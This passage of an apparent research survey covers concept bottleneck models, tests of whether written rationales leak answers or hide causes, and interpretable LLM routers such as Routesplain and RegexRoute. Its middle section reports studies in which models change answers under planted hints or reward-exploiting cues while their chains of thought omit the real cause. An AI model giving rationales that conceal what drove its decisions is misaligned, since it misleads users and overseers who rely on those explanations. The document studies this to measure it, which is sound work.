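Both changes reduced leakage in separate tests on news articles with images. The new predictor cut CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error, while the leakage loss cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075. Neither changed accuracy by more than about 0.2 points. But on birds with the larger encoder, f-CBM leaked more than the independent CBM, with a CTL of 0.045 compared with 0.025, though its label accuracy was 13 points higher.

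The low CTL scores are expected because the training loss targets the same quantity. An intervention test provides more independent support. When Moreau and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with reference values on the news articles, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy consistently improved. CT-CBM got worse, the label-free model hardly changed, and the independent model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly.

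The main weakness is that the reference values also come from machines. In one example, the scores for the concept "athletic performance" at first differed clearly between articles about food, music and technology, and training with the leakage loss brought them almost together. But if the reference scores had been higher for food than for technology, CTL would not have counted the difference as leakage, and the squared loss would have pushed the encoder to preserve it. The results are good evidence that f-CBM adds little label information to its reference scores, but human annotators would need to check whether those scores measure the concepts they are named after.

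### Naming the concepts after training

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, reverse the usual order by learning concept dimensions first and naming them afterwards. They attach small modules to several layers of a pretrained language model. Each module outputs a vector, and the label predictor receives only these vectors. Training uses no concept labels, only the label loss and penalties that favour a few active, non-overlapping dimensions. After training, two language models each propose a name for every dimension from the phrases that activate it most, and another language model chooses between the proposals.

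The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On AG News, the model's accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary RoBERTa and 94.5% for CB-LLM. For detecting toxic comments, F1 fell from 0.716 to 0.708. For classifying 28 emotions, the average F1 per emotion fell from 0.523 to 0.459, mostly because of rare emotions. Attaching the modules to a frozen network already trained on the emotion task recovered most of the loss, raising the average F1 to 0.509.

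Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether predictions depend on the concepts by zeroing the ten dimensions that most supported an emotion. The probability of that emotion fell by 28 percentage points on average, while removing ten random dimensions lowered it by 0.1 points. Removing ten other active dimensions would be a stricter control, because random dimensions are often nearly inactive. In the toxicity model, ten dimensions account for 96% of all concept activity, so a random ten will usually have almost none. Ranjbar and colleagues say that the test measures reliance on the dimensions and doesn't prove that they are clean concepts.

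They tested the names separately by using a language model to check 300 of them against the phrases and examples behind each one. It rated 65% as well supported, or 71% by a looser standard. One dimension was named "Politics", although most of its evidence was about sport, including "knee", "Champions League" and "Manchester United". A user who saw "Politics" as the reason for a decision would be misled even if removing that dimension changed the decision. Only a language model judged the names, so people might accept a higher or lower share.

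On AG News, Ranjbar and colleagues also measured how closely each concept was tied to a single class. CB-LLM had by far the highest score, 0.82, compared with 0.51 for their own model. A high score would be expected, because CB-LLM sets a concept to zero for every text outside its class. The score can't be used to tell whether CB-LLM's concepts are clear signs of a topic or partly restate the label.

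The toxicity experiment provides more direct evidence that the concept values carry unwanted information. When Ranjbar and colleagues replaced the identity group mentioned in a comment with another, the model's toxicity score (a logit) changed by 0.45 on average. The label predictor receives only the concept values, so those values must have changed with the group. The researchers then froze the rest of the model and trained multipliers for the concept values and a small adjustment to each label's baseline. This reduced the average change to 0.24 and lowered F1 by about 0.01. The procedure never used the concept names, so developers could apply it even where the names are wrong, but users would still need accurate names to recognise that a decision had depended on identity.

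## Tests of whether written rationales give away the answer or hide the reason

A router can use a language model's concepts in two ways. In the first, the language model lists the concepts in a query, and a separate step chooses a model using only that list. In the second, one language model reads the query, chooses a model and writes down its reasons. Both designs may produce the same output, such as "about Rust, needs debugging: use the large model", but only the first is a bottleneck. In the second, the language model sees the whole query when it decides, so its decision may not depend on the listed reasons at all.

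Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, belongs with the second design. The answer can depend on the written steps, but the model can still read the query, which acts as a side channel. Researchers therefore have to test from outside whether the written reasons match the decision. Some tests look for rationales that merely restate the answer, and others for rationales that omit what caused it.

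### Rationales that restate the answer

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. An explanation can do this just by stating the output. For example, "This query needs the large model" lets an observer predict the choice of the large model perfectly, but doesn't explain why it was chosen.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, found that even explanations written by people usually give away the answer. A language model trained as the observer, or simulator, could work out the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of commonsense questions and 97% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers also rated explanations that gave away the answer more highly. Hase and colleagues don't consider giving away the answer a fault in itself, since a good explanation often implies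 its conclusion, but they wanted to measure what else an explanation contributes.

Their leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) divides explanations into those that give away the model's output and those that don't. For each group, it calculates how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy over the input alone, then averages the two results:

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

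Suppose a router writes 100 rationales, 90 of which give away its choice:

| Rationales | Choices predicted from the query | Choices predicted from query and rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 leaking | 54 | 90 | 40 points |
| 10 non-leaking | 6 | 5 | −10 points |
| All 100 | 60 | 95 | 35 points |

The unadjusted gain is 35 points, but LAS is only 15, because the ten non-leaking rationales count as much as the 90 leaking ones. The adjustment reduces the credit for leakage without removing it, since the 40-point gain from the leaking rationales could come entirely from restating the choice. The score is also unstable when one group is small. If the simulator got one more of the ten right, LAS would rise by 5 points.

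Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to remove the giveaway itself. They first train a small model to predict the answer from the rationale and mark the words it relies on most. A small model can't follow much of an argument, so these tend to be words that simply reveal the answer. A second model then rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer, so "The answer is True" also appears as "The answer is False" while the correct answer stays the same. Finally, they train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using anything that differs between them. The score is the average improvement over a model that sees only the question:

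RORA = average of [log p(answer | question, rationale) − log p(answer | question)]

One of their questions is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale gives three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Jiang and colleagues compared such rationales with leaky versions across a whole set of yes-or-no questions:

| Score | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer reworded as a statement | Answer only |
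|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its corrections | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

The bare answer scored 0.673 without the corrections, close to the 0.69 nats of uncertainty in an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With the corrections, adding the answer to the facts made almost no difference to the score. LAS scored the reworded question higher than the facts. It was undefined when every rationale leaked, because the non-leaking group was empty. An intermediate method, *REV* (2022), measures what a rationale adds to such a reworded statement. In the same comparison, it still scored the bare answer higher (0.147) than the facts (−0.038).

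RORA measures how well a rationale supports an answer, not how faithful it is to the way a model reached that answer.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Recent work mostly asks the observer to predict the model's answer to a different but related question. Restating the first answer is then much less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose descriptions differ in one or two features. The observer sees the model's answer for the first patient and predicts its answer for the second, with and without the model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

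normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, that is 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This is good evidence that explanations contain some information about how models decide.

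For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve.

Restating the answer can still help in a related test, in which the observer studies several decisions with their explanations and then predicts new ones. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so that observers couldn't simply classify the new texts themselves. They then tried an explanation that only named the predicted class. It beat every real concept method, because an observer who learns that Class_0 means "surgeon" can classify the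 texts without knowing anything about the model. Methods such as CB-LLM, which tie each concept to a class in advance, may score well for the same reason.

Keeping the real class names didn't solve the problem, because observers then scored above 70% on several datasets without any examples or explanations. For one set of medical professions, concepts such as "teeth" and "board-certified" led to the same score (71.2%) as an unhelpful list about scholarship and professors. The observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

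The form of the explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that chain-of-thought rationales helped an observer more than sentences listing the most influential parts of the input. The observer was again a language model, and the paper does not establish how closely the model's predictions match people's.

### Rationales that leave out a cause

Turpin and colleagues showed the opposite failure, in which rationales hide the reason for an answer, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or worked examples whose answers followed a pattern. The models often changed their answers to match but gave other reasons in their chains of thought.

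In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied this approach to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in metadata, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

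Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted these rates better than model size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will often miss the hint's influence. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but it may also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out many other details.

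The exact rates depend on how researchers identify a disclosure. Young found that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so modest differences between studies may not reflect differences between models.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They generated many chains of thought for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggested answer, one small model's chance of mentioning it at least once approached 90% with 16 attempts. The model rarely mentioned hints in metadata or visual markings, however many attempts it made. Replacing some rationales that never mentioned the hint with three dots changed the answer, which showed that those rationales had still affected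 it.

Omitting a cause doesn't make the stated reasons false, but a user normally reads one rationale, not 16. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts would mean only about 13% per attempt, so someone checking a decision for bias would miss the hint most of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that models more often reported following a preference when it was explicit and came from the user than when it was implicit or came from a tool's output. For a router, a preference buried in a retrieved document may therefore be harder to detect than one in the query. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, and found that the reasoning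 texts were still 96% as similar to each other as when the answers matched. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly with its answer.

Training can make a model's written reasoning disclose more of what influenced its answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that helped an observer predict the model's answer to a changed question. This raised the score for detecting the influence of planted hints by 35 points, but the score didn't improve for hints that argued against an answer. The observer's accuracy rose by only 2 points for more general changes to the question. A model that passes a hint test may therefore still leave other causes of its answer out of its reasoning.

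### Changing one concept in the text

Hint tests can find only causes that researchers plant. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, look for causes already in the text. A language model lists the concepts in a question, then rewrites the question to change or remove one of them. The researchers ask both versions repeatedly and calculate two quantities for each concept:

- The causal effect is the KL divergence between the answer distributions after and before the change, averaged over the alternative values of the concept.
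- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, for the original and changed questions, that present the concept as a reason.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect on the decision and how often the rationales cite it. Suppose a router chooses the large model for a query 80% of the time, and its rationales always cite the programming language, Rust, but never the query's length. Changing the language to Python lowers the rate to 78%, an effect of 0.001 nats. Shortening the query without changing its content lowers the rate to 30%, an effect of 0.58 nats, so the rationales cite the wrong reason.

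Matton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. One was asking for help with measurements while the other checked the oven, and the models had to say who was incompetent or choose "undetermined":

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: share citing it | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: share citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
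| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's faithfulness score was −0.34. It nearly always answered "undetermined", citing the question's ambiguity, but often chose the man asking for help when the text no longer mentioned wealth. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model cautious about social identity, and that its explanations concealed this caution. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answers. Because a single correlation can be high even when explanations omit an influential concept, developers should also examine each concept separately.

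The test also found omissions in the explanations of answers to medical questions. In one case, a patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The models tested are old, and the test used only 30 questions from each dataset, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

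Mayne and colleagues argue that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts. Suppose a router chooses the large model if a query is about either Rust or memory errors. If a query is about both, removing only one doesn't change the router's choice, so neither appears to have an effect. Testing pairs of concepts would reveal this, but ten concepts make 45 pairs.

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make many successive edits to texts to cover more combinations of concepts. The language model under study predicts a class for each text, proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, and edits the texts one concept at a time. For example, it might change "a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "a strong headache since this morning". The method keeps an edit only if the intended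 concept changes and at most one or two others do. An algorithm then uses the collected examples to draw a graph of which concepts influence each other and the prediction. The concepts linked directly to a given concept in the graph predicted it better than alternative sets did, and the same was true for the model's prediction.

The graph is weaker evidence about hidden causes, because the method assumes that the text affects the prediction only through the listed concepts. If a missing concept such as query length mattered, the graph couldn't show it. Each concept's value also includes which classes the concept supports, according to the model. A "headache" value that means "supports migraine" already contains part of the prediction, so good predictions from such values don't rule out leakage.

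### Comparing rationales with internal representations

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, look inside the model. They extract the concepts from an explanation and check whether each one appears in the model's internal activations or influences its answer. The score is the share of the p concepts that pass:

F = (1/p) × number of concepts with a positive internal score

One example asks for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". If its explanation names Bergman, the method translates the model's activations into text and checks whether he appears there. The method detected the intermediate step named in the explanation for 69% of Gemma-2-27B's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. For a version of Mistral 7B, the figures were 51% and 33%.

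As with the probes described earlier, finding Bergman in the activations doesn't show that the model used him to reach the answer. *NeuroFaith* also includes a version that changes the activations and measures the effect, which is better evidence. Both versions score only the concepts that the explanation mentions, so a hiring explanation that cited experience but left out the effect of gender could still score 1.

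Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give a reason for caution about methods that only read activations. They collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Three tools for reading activations didn't help a strong language model predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. The tools usually detected both the concept and the behaviour, but one of them explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

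Leakage can also return when developers build a separate explanation from a model's internal signals. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier's decisions with rules over a few internal signals, each named after a word. With 16 signals, the rules reproduced an average of 88.8% of decisions across six tasks. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the signals from the text. Training it on the classifier's decisions as well raised its agreement with the classifier from 91.1% to 93.3%, but did not make it reproduce the original signals more faithfully. Joint training can have the same effect in CBMs.

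### Applying the tests to extracted concepts

Most of these tests can be adapted to a list of extracted concepts, but LAS isn't suitable for a true bottleneck. The decision step computes its choice from the concept values alone, so a good enough simulator can always do the same. Every list then counts as leaking, and the score is undefined. The table shows how the tests could apply to each design:

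| Test | When one model decides and lists reasons | When a separate step sees only the concepts | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | Yes, if some lists don't give away the choice | No | Many decisions to train a simulator |
| RORA | Yes, to find lists that only restate the choice | Only as a check for concepts that restate the label | Training an evaluator |
| Class-name baseline | Yes | Yes | The same test on a list that only names the class |
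| Changed question | Yes | Yes, to see whether the values help predict new decisions | Related queries and an observer |
| Planted hint | Check whether the list mentions it | Check which concept values change | Repeated runs |
| One-concept edit | Compare the effect with the stated reasons | Check that only the intended value changes | Reliable edits and repeated runs |
| *NeuroFaith* | Yes | Only for the extraction step | Access to the model's activations |

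Planted hints and concept edits are the most practical tests for developers who can only prompt a language model. In a bottleneck, they can reveal leakage without a full set of hand-labelled concepts, because each query is compared with a changed version of itself. If adding "my manager wants the best model" raises the value for "about Rust", that value depends on something other than the programming language. People should still check a sample of the edits, since a language model that confuses two concepts may make the same mistake when editing the text and labelling the result.

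Testing ten concepts on 100 queries, with one edit per concept and the 50 responses per version that Matton and colleagues used, would take 55,000 runs. A bottleneck with a fixed decision rule needs fewer, because developers can calculate directly how each concept value affects the decision and rerun only the extraction.

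## Language-model routers that decide from concepts

In *Routesplain*, Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) built a router in which one small network reads concepts such as the task and the programming language from a query, and another chooses a language model from those concepts alone. The researchers claim "intelligible, faithful rationales" without a loss of performance. The router has a genuine bottleneck, and a user could check most of its concepts by reading the query. The exception is a group of concepts called complexity, whose true values come from the performance of the same models that the router chooses between.

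### How Routesplain chooses a model

The researchers collected 38,685 software queries whose answers a program can check:

| Source | Queries | Tasks | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 12,528 | Completing, writing and repairing Python code | Domains and libraries |
| CRUXEval | 1,600 | Predicting the input or output of a Python function | Little |
| MMLU-ProX (computer science) | 11,890 | Multiple-choice questions | 29 natural languages |
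| MultiPL-E | 12,667 | Completing code | 18 programming languages |

They ran every query on 16 models, with prices ranging from $0.40 per million output tokens for GPT-4.1 nano to $60 for o1. Stronger models have since appeared, but the results show why a router might help. The reasoning model o3 answered 99.5% of the CRUXEval queries correctly, but the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini did best on MultiPL-E, at 57.0%. In four of the eight tasks, GPT-4.1 nano was the cheapest model that answered correctly for most queries.

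Two ready-made embedding models turn each query into a vector. The concept encoder, a two-layer network, uses this vector to predict the task, the domain (such as cryptography or networking), the required libraries, the natural language, the programming language and three measures of complexity. The label predictor f, also a two-layer network, turns those values into a score for each of the 16 language models, and the query goes to the one with the highest score.

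Training is independent, so f learns from the true concepts c. It minimises the sum over the training queries of

L(f(c), m) + λ f(c) · cost

Here m records which models answered correctly, and "cost" lists the price of running the query on each model. The weight λ sets how much price counts relative to accuracy, and at λ = 0 only accuracy counts.

Štorek and colleagues base their claim of faithfulness on Routesplain's architecture, in which the label predictor receives only the concepts as input. Chains of thought and probes can't provide that guarantee. Training the encoder and label predictor independently strengthens their case, because the routing loss can't push hidden information into the value for "Python" and the label predictor can't learn to decode such information from the encoder's output. The encoder also gets most concepts right, with F1 scores above 99% for tasks, domains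 and natural languages, and of 94% for programming languages. If a value is wrong, a user can change it and get a new routing choice.

### Near parity with a black box

When cost was ignored, Routesplain chose a model that answered correctly for 62.27% of the test queries, compared with 63.46% for a black-box network that used the same embeddings, a small but statistically significant difference. Across 20 values of λ, the black box was significantly better at three, Routesplain was significantly better at one, and neither was significantly better at the other 16. Routesplain also did better than two other black-box routers across the range of costs. The abstract's claim that it equals or surpasses all black-box baselines is therefore nearly right, but it does not hold when accuracy is the only goal.

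Despite this result, *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the concepts hold nearly everything in a query that matters for routing. The study compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the leading five differed by 0.22 points on average. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. A simple method that finds similar training queries and copies what worked for them did about as well as any trained network. Training on 302,371 queries instead of 23,027, with a larger encoder and fine-tuning, added 1.24 points.

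Lu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. On hard queries, which only a few models get right, the routers kept choosing the overall favourites, although correct answers were spread much more evenly across models. These queries accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. If black-box routers extract so little from a query, a concept list could be far from complete and still match them.

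Routers with equal accuracy can also choose models for different reasons. On one benchmark, pairs of leading routers chose different models on 16% to 70% of queries, yet their accuracy typically differed by about 0.3 points, because each solved queries that the other missed. So although Routesplain's concepts can explain its own choices, they don't necessarily explain those of a black-box router with the same accuracy.

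### Removing, correcting and flipping concepts

Štorek and colleagues tested each group of concepts in two ways. They removed the group and retrained the router, and they also left the router as it was and replaced the group's predicted values with the true ones. The table gives the router's accuracy with no cost pressure and with strong cost pressure:

| Concept group | Removed, λ = 0 | Removed, λ = 4 | True values, λ = 0 | True values, λ = 4 |
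|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full router) | 62.27% | 53.98% | 62.27% | 53.98% |
| Tasks | 62.27% | 53.48% | 62.30% | 53.89% |
| Domains | 62.19% | 53.81% | 62.27% | 53.92% |
| Libraries | 61.69% | 52.56% | 62.26% | 53.92% |
| Natural languages | 62.11% | 52.71% | 62.26% | 53.90% |
| Programming languages | 60.43% | 51.08% | 62.27% | 53.98% |
| Complexity | 61.45% | 48.43% | 66.32% | 57.02% |

The concept that matters most to the router is programming language when it ignores price and complexity when it takes price into account. Natural language matters mainly when price counts, which fits the finding that expensive models handle most languages well while cheap ones struggle with languages such as Wolof.

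Supplying the true libraries or programming languages did not raise accuracy, although the encoder's F1 score for libraries was only 75%. The label predictor is apparently robust to those errors. Supplying the true complexity values raised accuracy by 3.04 to 4.05 points, depending on λ. Štorek and colleagues conclude that poor complexity estimates are the main factor limiting the router's performance, and they recommend a specialised model to predict complexity.

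They also tested whether changing one concept shifts the choice of model in the expected direction. For each of five pairs of programming languages, such as PHP and Rust, they wrote 1,000 artificial concept lists for code completion in English, with random complexity and no libraries. Then they switched only the programming language. The probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language rose by 37.03 percentage points, and those models moved up 2.65 places in the ranking on average.

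This effect is large and sensible, but it concerns only the label predictor. The researchers wrote the concept lists directly, so no query passed through the encoder. The test shows how the router responds to the value "Rust" but not what makes the encoder output it. Finding that out would require one-concept edits like those in the previous section, such as translating the code in real queries from PHP to Rust.

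### Complexity computed from the outcome

Routesplain's three complexity values are the shares of reasoning models, other models, and all 16 models that failed the query. The true values therefore come from the same record of right and wrong answers that the router has to predict. The objection below is an inference from these definitions, and the paper's experiments do not test it.

Imagine a pool with one reasoning model and one ordinary model. "Reasoning complexity" is then 0 if the reasoning model is right and 1 if it is wrong, and "general complexity" gives the same information about the ordinary model. The two "concepts" are the answer sheet. In a larger pool they only summarise the answer sheet, but the summary is often enough. With an illustrative split of 6 reasoning models and 10 others, the true values reveal the following:

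| Reasoning models that failed | Other models that failed | What the router learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 10 of 10 | Any reasoning model is right, and every other model is wrong |
| 6 of 6 | 0 of 10 | Any non-reasoning model is right |
| 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | Every model is right, so the cheapest will do |
| 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | No model is right, so paying more is pointless |
| 2 of 6 | 9 of 10 | A random reasoning model is right 67% of the time, a random other model 10% |

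Nobody could determine the complexity values just by reading the query. To correct them, a user would have to run all 16 models and grade their answers, whereas she can correct "PHP" by seeing that the code is in Rust. After running the models, she would no longer need the router, because she would already have a correct answer if any model had produced one.

The gain of 3.04 to 4.05 points therefore overstates what a human-readable notion of difficulty could add, because it estimates the value of knowing the models' exact failure rates. Part of the gain may instead come from a mismatch between training and use. The label predictor learned from exact complexity values, but in use it receives estimates that are off by 0.176 on average, which for the whole pool would be nearly three models out of 16. A label predictor trained on such estimates might learn to rely on them less and recover part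 of the gain without a better measure of difficulty.

The reported accuracy of 62.27% is still legitimate, because when a new query arrives, the router has only the encoder's estimate of complexity, which comes from the text. The problem is with the explanation. A high complexity value means that these models will probably fail, which is a sensible reason to choose a stronger model but doesn't identify what makes the query hard. The encoder learned to make this forecast from the embeddings and the models' past results, just as a black-box router does, so Routesplain in effect has a small black box inside its bottleneck. The complexity value also depends on which models are in the pool. If 8 of 16 models fail a query, the total complexity is 0.5, but if the operator drops four of the models that failed, it falls to 0.33.

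This isn't leakage by the definitions used earlier, just as it wasn't for the restaurant concept "overall impression". A score that compares predicted with true concepts therefore can't detect it. For example, surplus accuracy would be zero at λ = 0, because the router with true complexity values reaches 66.32% and the actual router scores lower.

A fairer ceiling would exclude complexity. Using true values for the other groups made almost no difference, so the accuracy of the router without complexity is a reasonable estimate of what the remaining concepts support. When only accuracy counts, that router reaches 61.45%, 0.82 points below the full router, so most of Routesplain's accuracy in this setting doesn't depend on the problematic complexity group. At λ = 4, the difference is 5.55 points. These differences measure only accuracy, though, and the version without complexity may have sent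 more queries to cheap models. Still, a company that uses a router to save money would operate in the range where complexity matters most.

### Concepts that act as dataset labels

Even a concept with an accurate name may influence the router's choice for a reason that its name doesn't suggest. In Routesplain's data, every query in a programming language other than Python comes from one source, MultiPL-E, and the questions in 29 natural languages all come from MMLU-ProX. The concept "the query is about Rust" therefore also identifies the query as a MultiPL-E completion problem. The other concepts already identify most tasks, which probably explains why removing the task concepts didn't reduce performance at λ = 0. Štorek and colleagues similarly attribute the result to the lack of variety within tasks, and note that the router may not transfer well to other kinds of query.

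The distinction matters because models can do well or badly on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its subject. Grok 3 mini was 52 points more accurate than the full Grok 3 on the Java problems. A quirk of the format, such as how each model wraps its code, is a more likely cause than better knowledge of Java, although the paper doesn't investigate this. A router trained on these results would learn to prefer the smaller model for "Java", and the concept given in its rationale would be the one it used. But the preference might be wrong for a user who asks why her Java program runs slowly.

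In September, much the same group that described the plateau published *Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its router, RegexRoute, replaces the embedding with 128 regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. One counts digits, so "Add 17 and 8." gets a value of 3. Others count capitalised words, mathematical symbols or fragments of computer code.

The patterns come from unlabelled web pages, code, mathematics and chat. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activations into simpler features, supplies 16,384 features, and a clustering algorithm groups those that tend to be active in the same documents into 128 families. Claude Opus 5 then writes several patterns for each family, and the one whose counts best follow the family's activity is kept. An ensemble of decision trees learns to predict each candidate model's score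 from the 128 counts. Because the patterns were fixed before the router was given any results from the candidate models, none of the counts can contain the outcome the way Routesplain's complexity does.

On four benchmarks, this router was 76.43% accurate on average, compared with 76.41% for the best neural embedding and 73.50% for always using the best single model. With only 32 patterns, it reached 76.06%. It chose a model in about 2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

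Each count depends only on what its pattern matches, so it can't carry hidden information, but the patterns' names are less reliable. The pattern called "legal_formal_cnt" counts semicolons and lower-case words of nine or more letters, among other things, so a question about photographing waterfalls would raise its count. The list also contains repeats, including three identical digit counters. A developer who wants to know why RegexRoute chose a model should therefore read the patterns and ignore their names.

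Lu and colleagues also examined which queries the trained router groups together. For each test query, they found the 20 others that most often ended up in the same branches of the decision trees. On average, 68.24% of these came from the same source dataset, compared with 17.55% for random pairs. The models' scores on neighbouring queries were also more similar than expected by chance, but by a smaller margin (64.97% similarity against 57.74%). A network using Qwen2.5-0.5B embeddings gave almost the same figures, so the result isn't specific to regular expressions.

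Benchmarks wrap their questions in fixed templates, such as an opening line that announces multiple-choice questions, and a router can learn to associate a template with whichever model did well on that benchmark. The researchers had already removed these templates, the most obvious clues to a question's source, for every method they compared. The patterns could still separate the sources, because competition mathematics contains LaTeX (a notation for formulas) and questions about stories contain long stretches of prose.

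This separation can be useful, because mathematics problems and reading questions call for different abilities and a router should distinguish them. But suppose model A gets 80% of a mathematics benchmark right and model B 60%, while on a history benchmark the figures are reversed. Only the mathematics questions contain LaTeX. A router that sends LaTeX to A and everything else to B will be 80% accurate, against 70% for either model alone. Suppose physics questions are then added, also in LaTeX, and B is the better model for them, at 80% against 60%. The router will still send them all to A. The rationale "contains LaTeX" describes these questions as accurately as before, but it was never a good reason to choose A, because it only identified which benchmark a question came from.

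RegexRoute's robustness tests don't settle whether this happens. When a language model misspelt, reworded or paraphrased the test queries, average accuracy fell only from 76.43% to 75.62%. This shows that the router doesn't depend on exact wording, but a paraphrased mathematics problem still comes from the mathematics benchmark and probably still contains LaTeX. The researchers also reused the models' scores on the original queries, so the tests don't measure how rewording affects the models' answers.

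### Free-form tags and fitted difficulty

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *TagRouter*, let a language model describe each query in its own words. They began with user queries from Baidu's cloud service, for which the model produced 14,352 different tags. After they dropped rare tags and merged similar ones, 1,601 remained. A small model learned to write the tags, and each tag has a score for every candidate model, based on how often that model's answers won, tied or lost against those of a large reference model. To route a query, TagRouter adds up the scores of its tags:

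chosen model = the model M with the highest sum of score(M, t) over the query's tags t

Because the scores are added together, a user can see exactly how much each tag contributed. The models' results affect the scores, which is appropriate because a score is supposed to record how well a model handles a kind of query. Routesplain's complexity concept, by contrast, puts those results into the description of the query itself.

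When the router chose between two models, a language-model judge accepted 83.60% of the answers, compared with 78.76% when the larger model answered everything, and the cost was 17% lower. Three existing routers also did slightly better when Chen and colleagues gave them the tags instead of the query, so this bottleneck didn't reduce performance. Štorek and colleagues object that the open vocabulary of tags is so large and unconstrained that it makes decisions harder to interpret and correct. The router also replaces each tag it writes with the most similar one on the list, so the tag that determines the score may differ from the one the model wrote.

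Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, borrow from item response theory, which testing agencies use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. The simpler version of their router predicts

P(model j answers query i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ · θⱼ + bᵢ))

Here bᵢ is the query's difficulty, θⱼ lists the model's abilities in 25 unnamed dimensions, and aᵢ determines how much each ability matters for the query. Training fits all of these to the models' results, so "difficulty" is whatever number best predicts success and failure. The same is true of Routesplain's complexity, but this router's difficulty is explicitly a fitted quantity.

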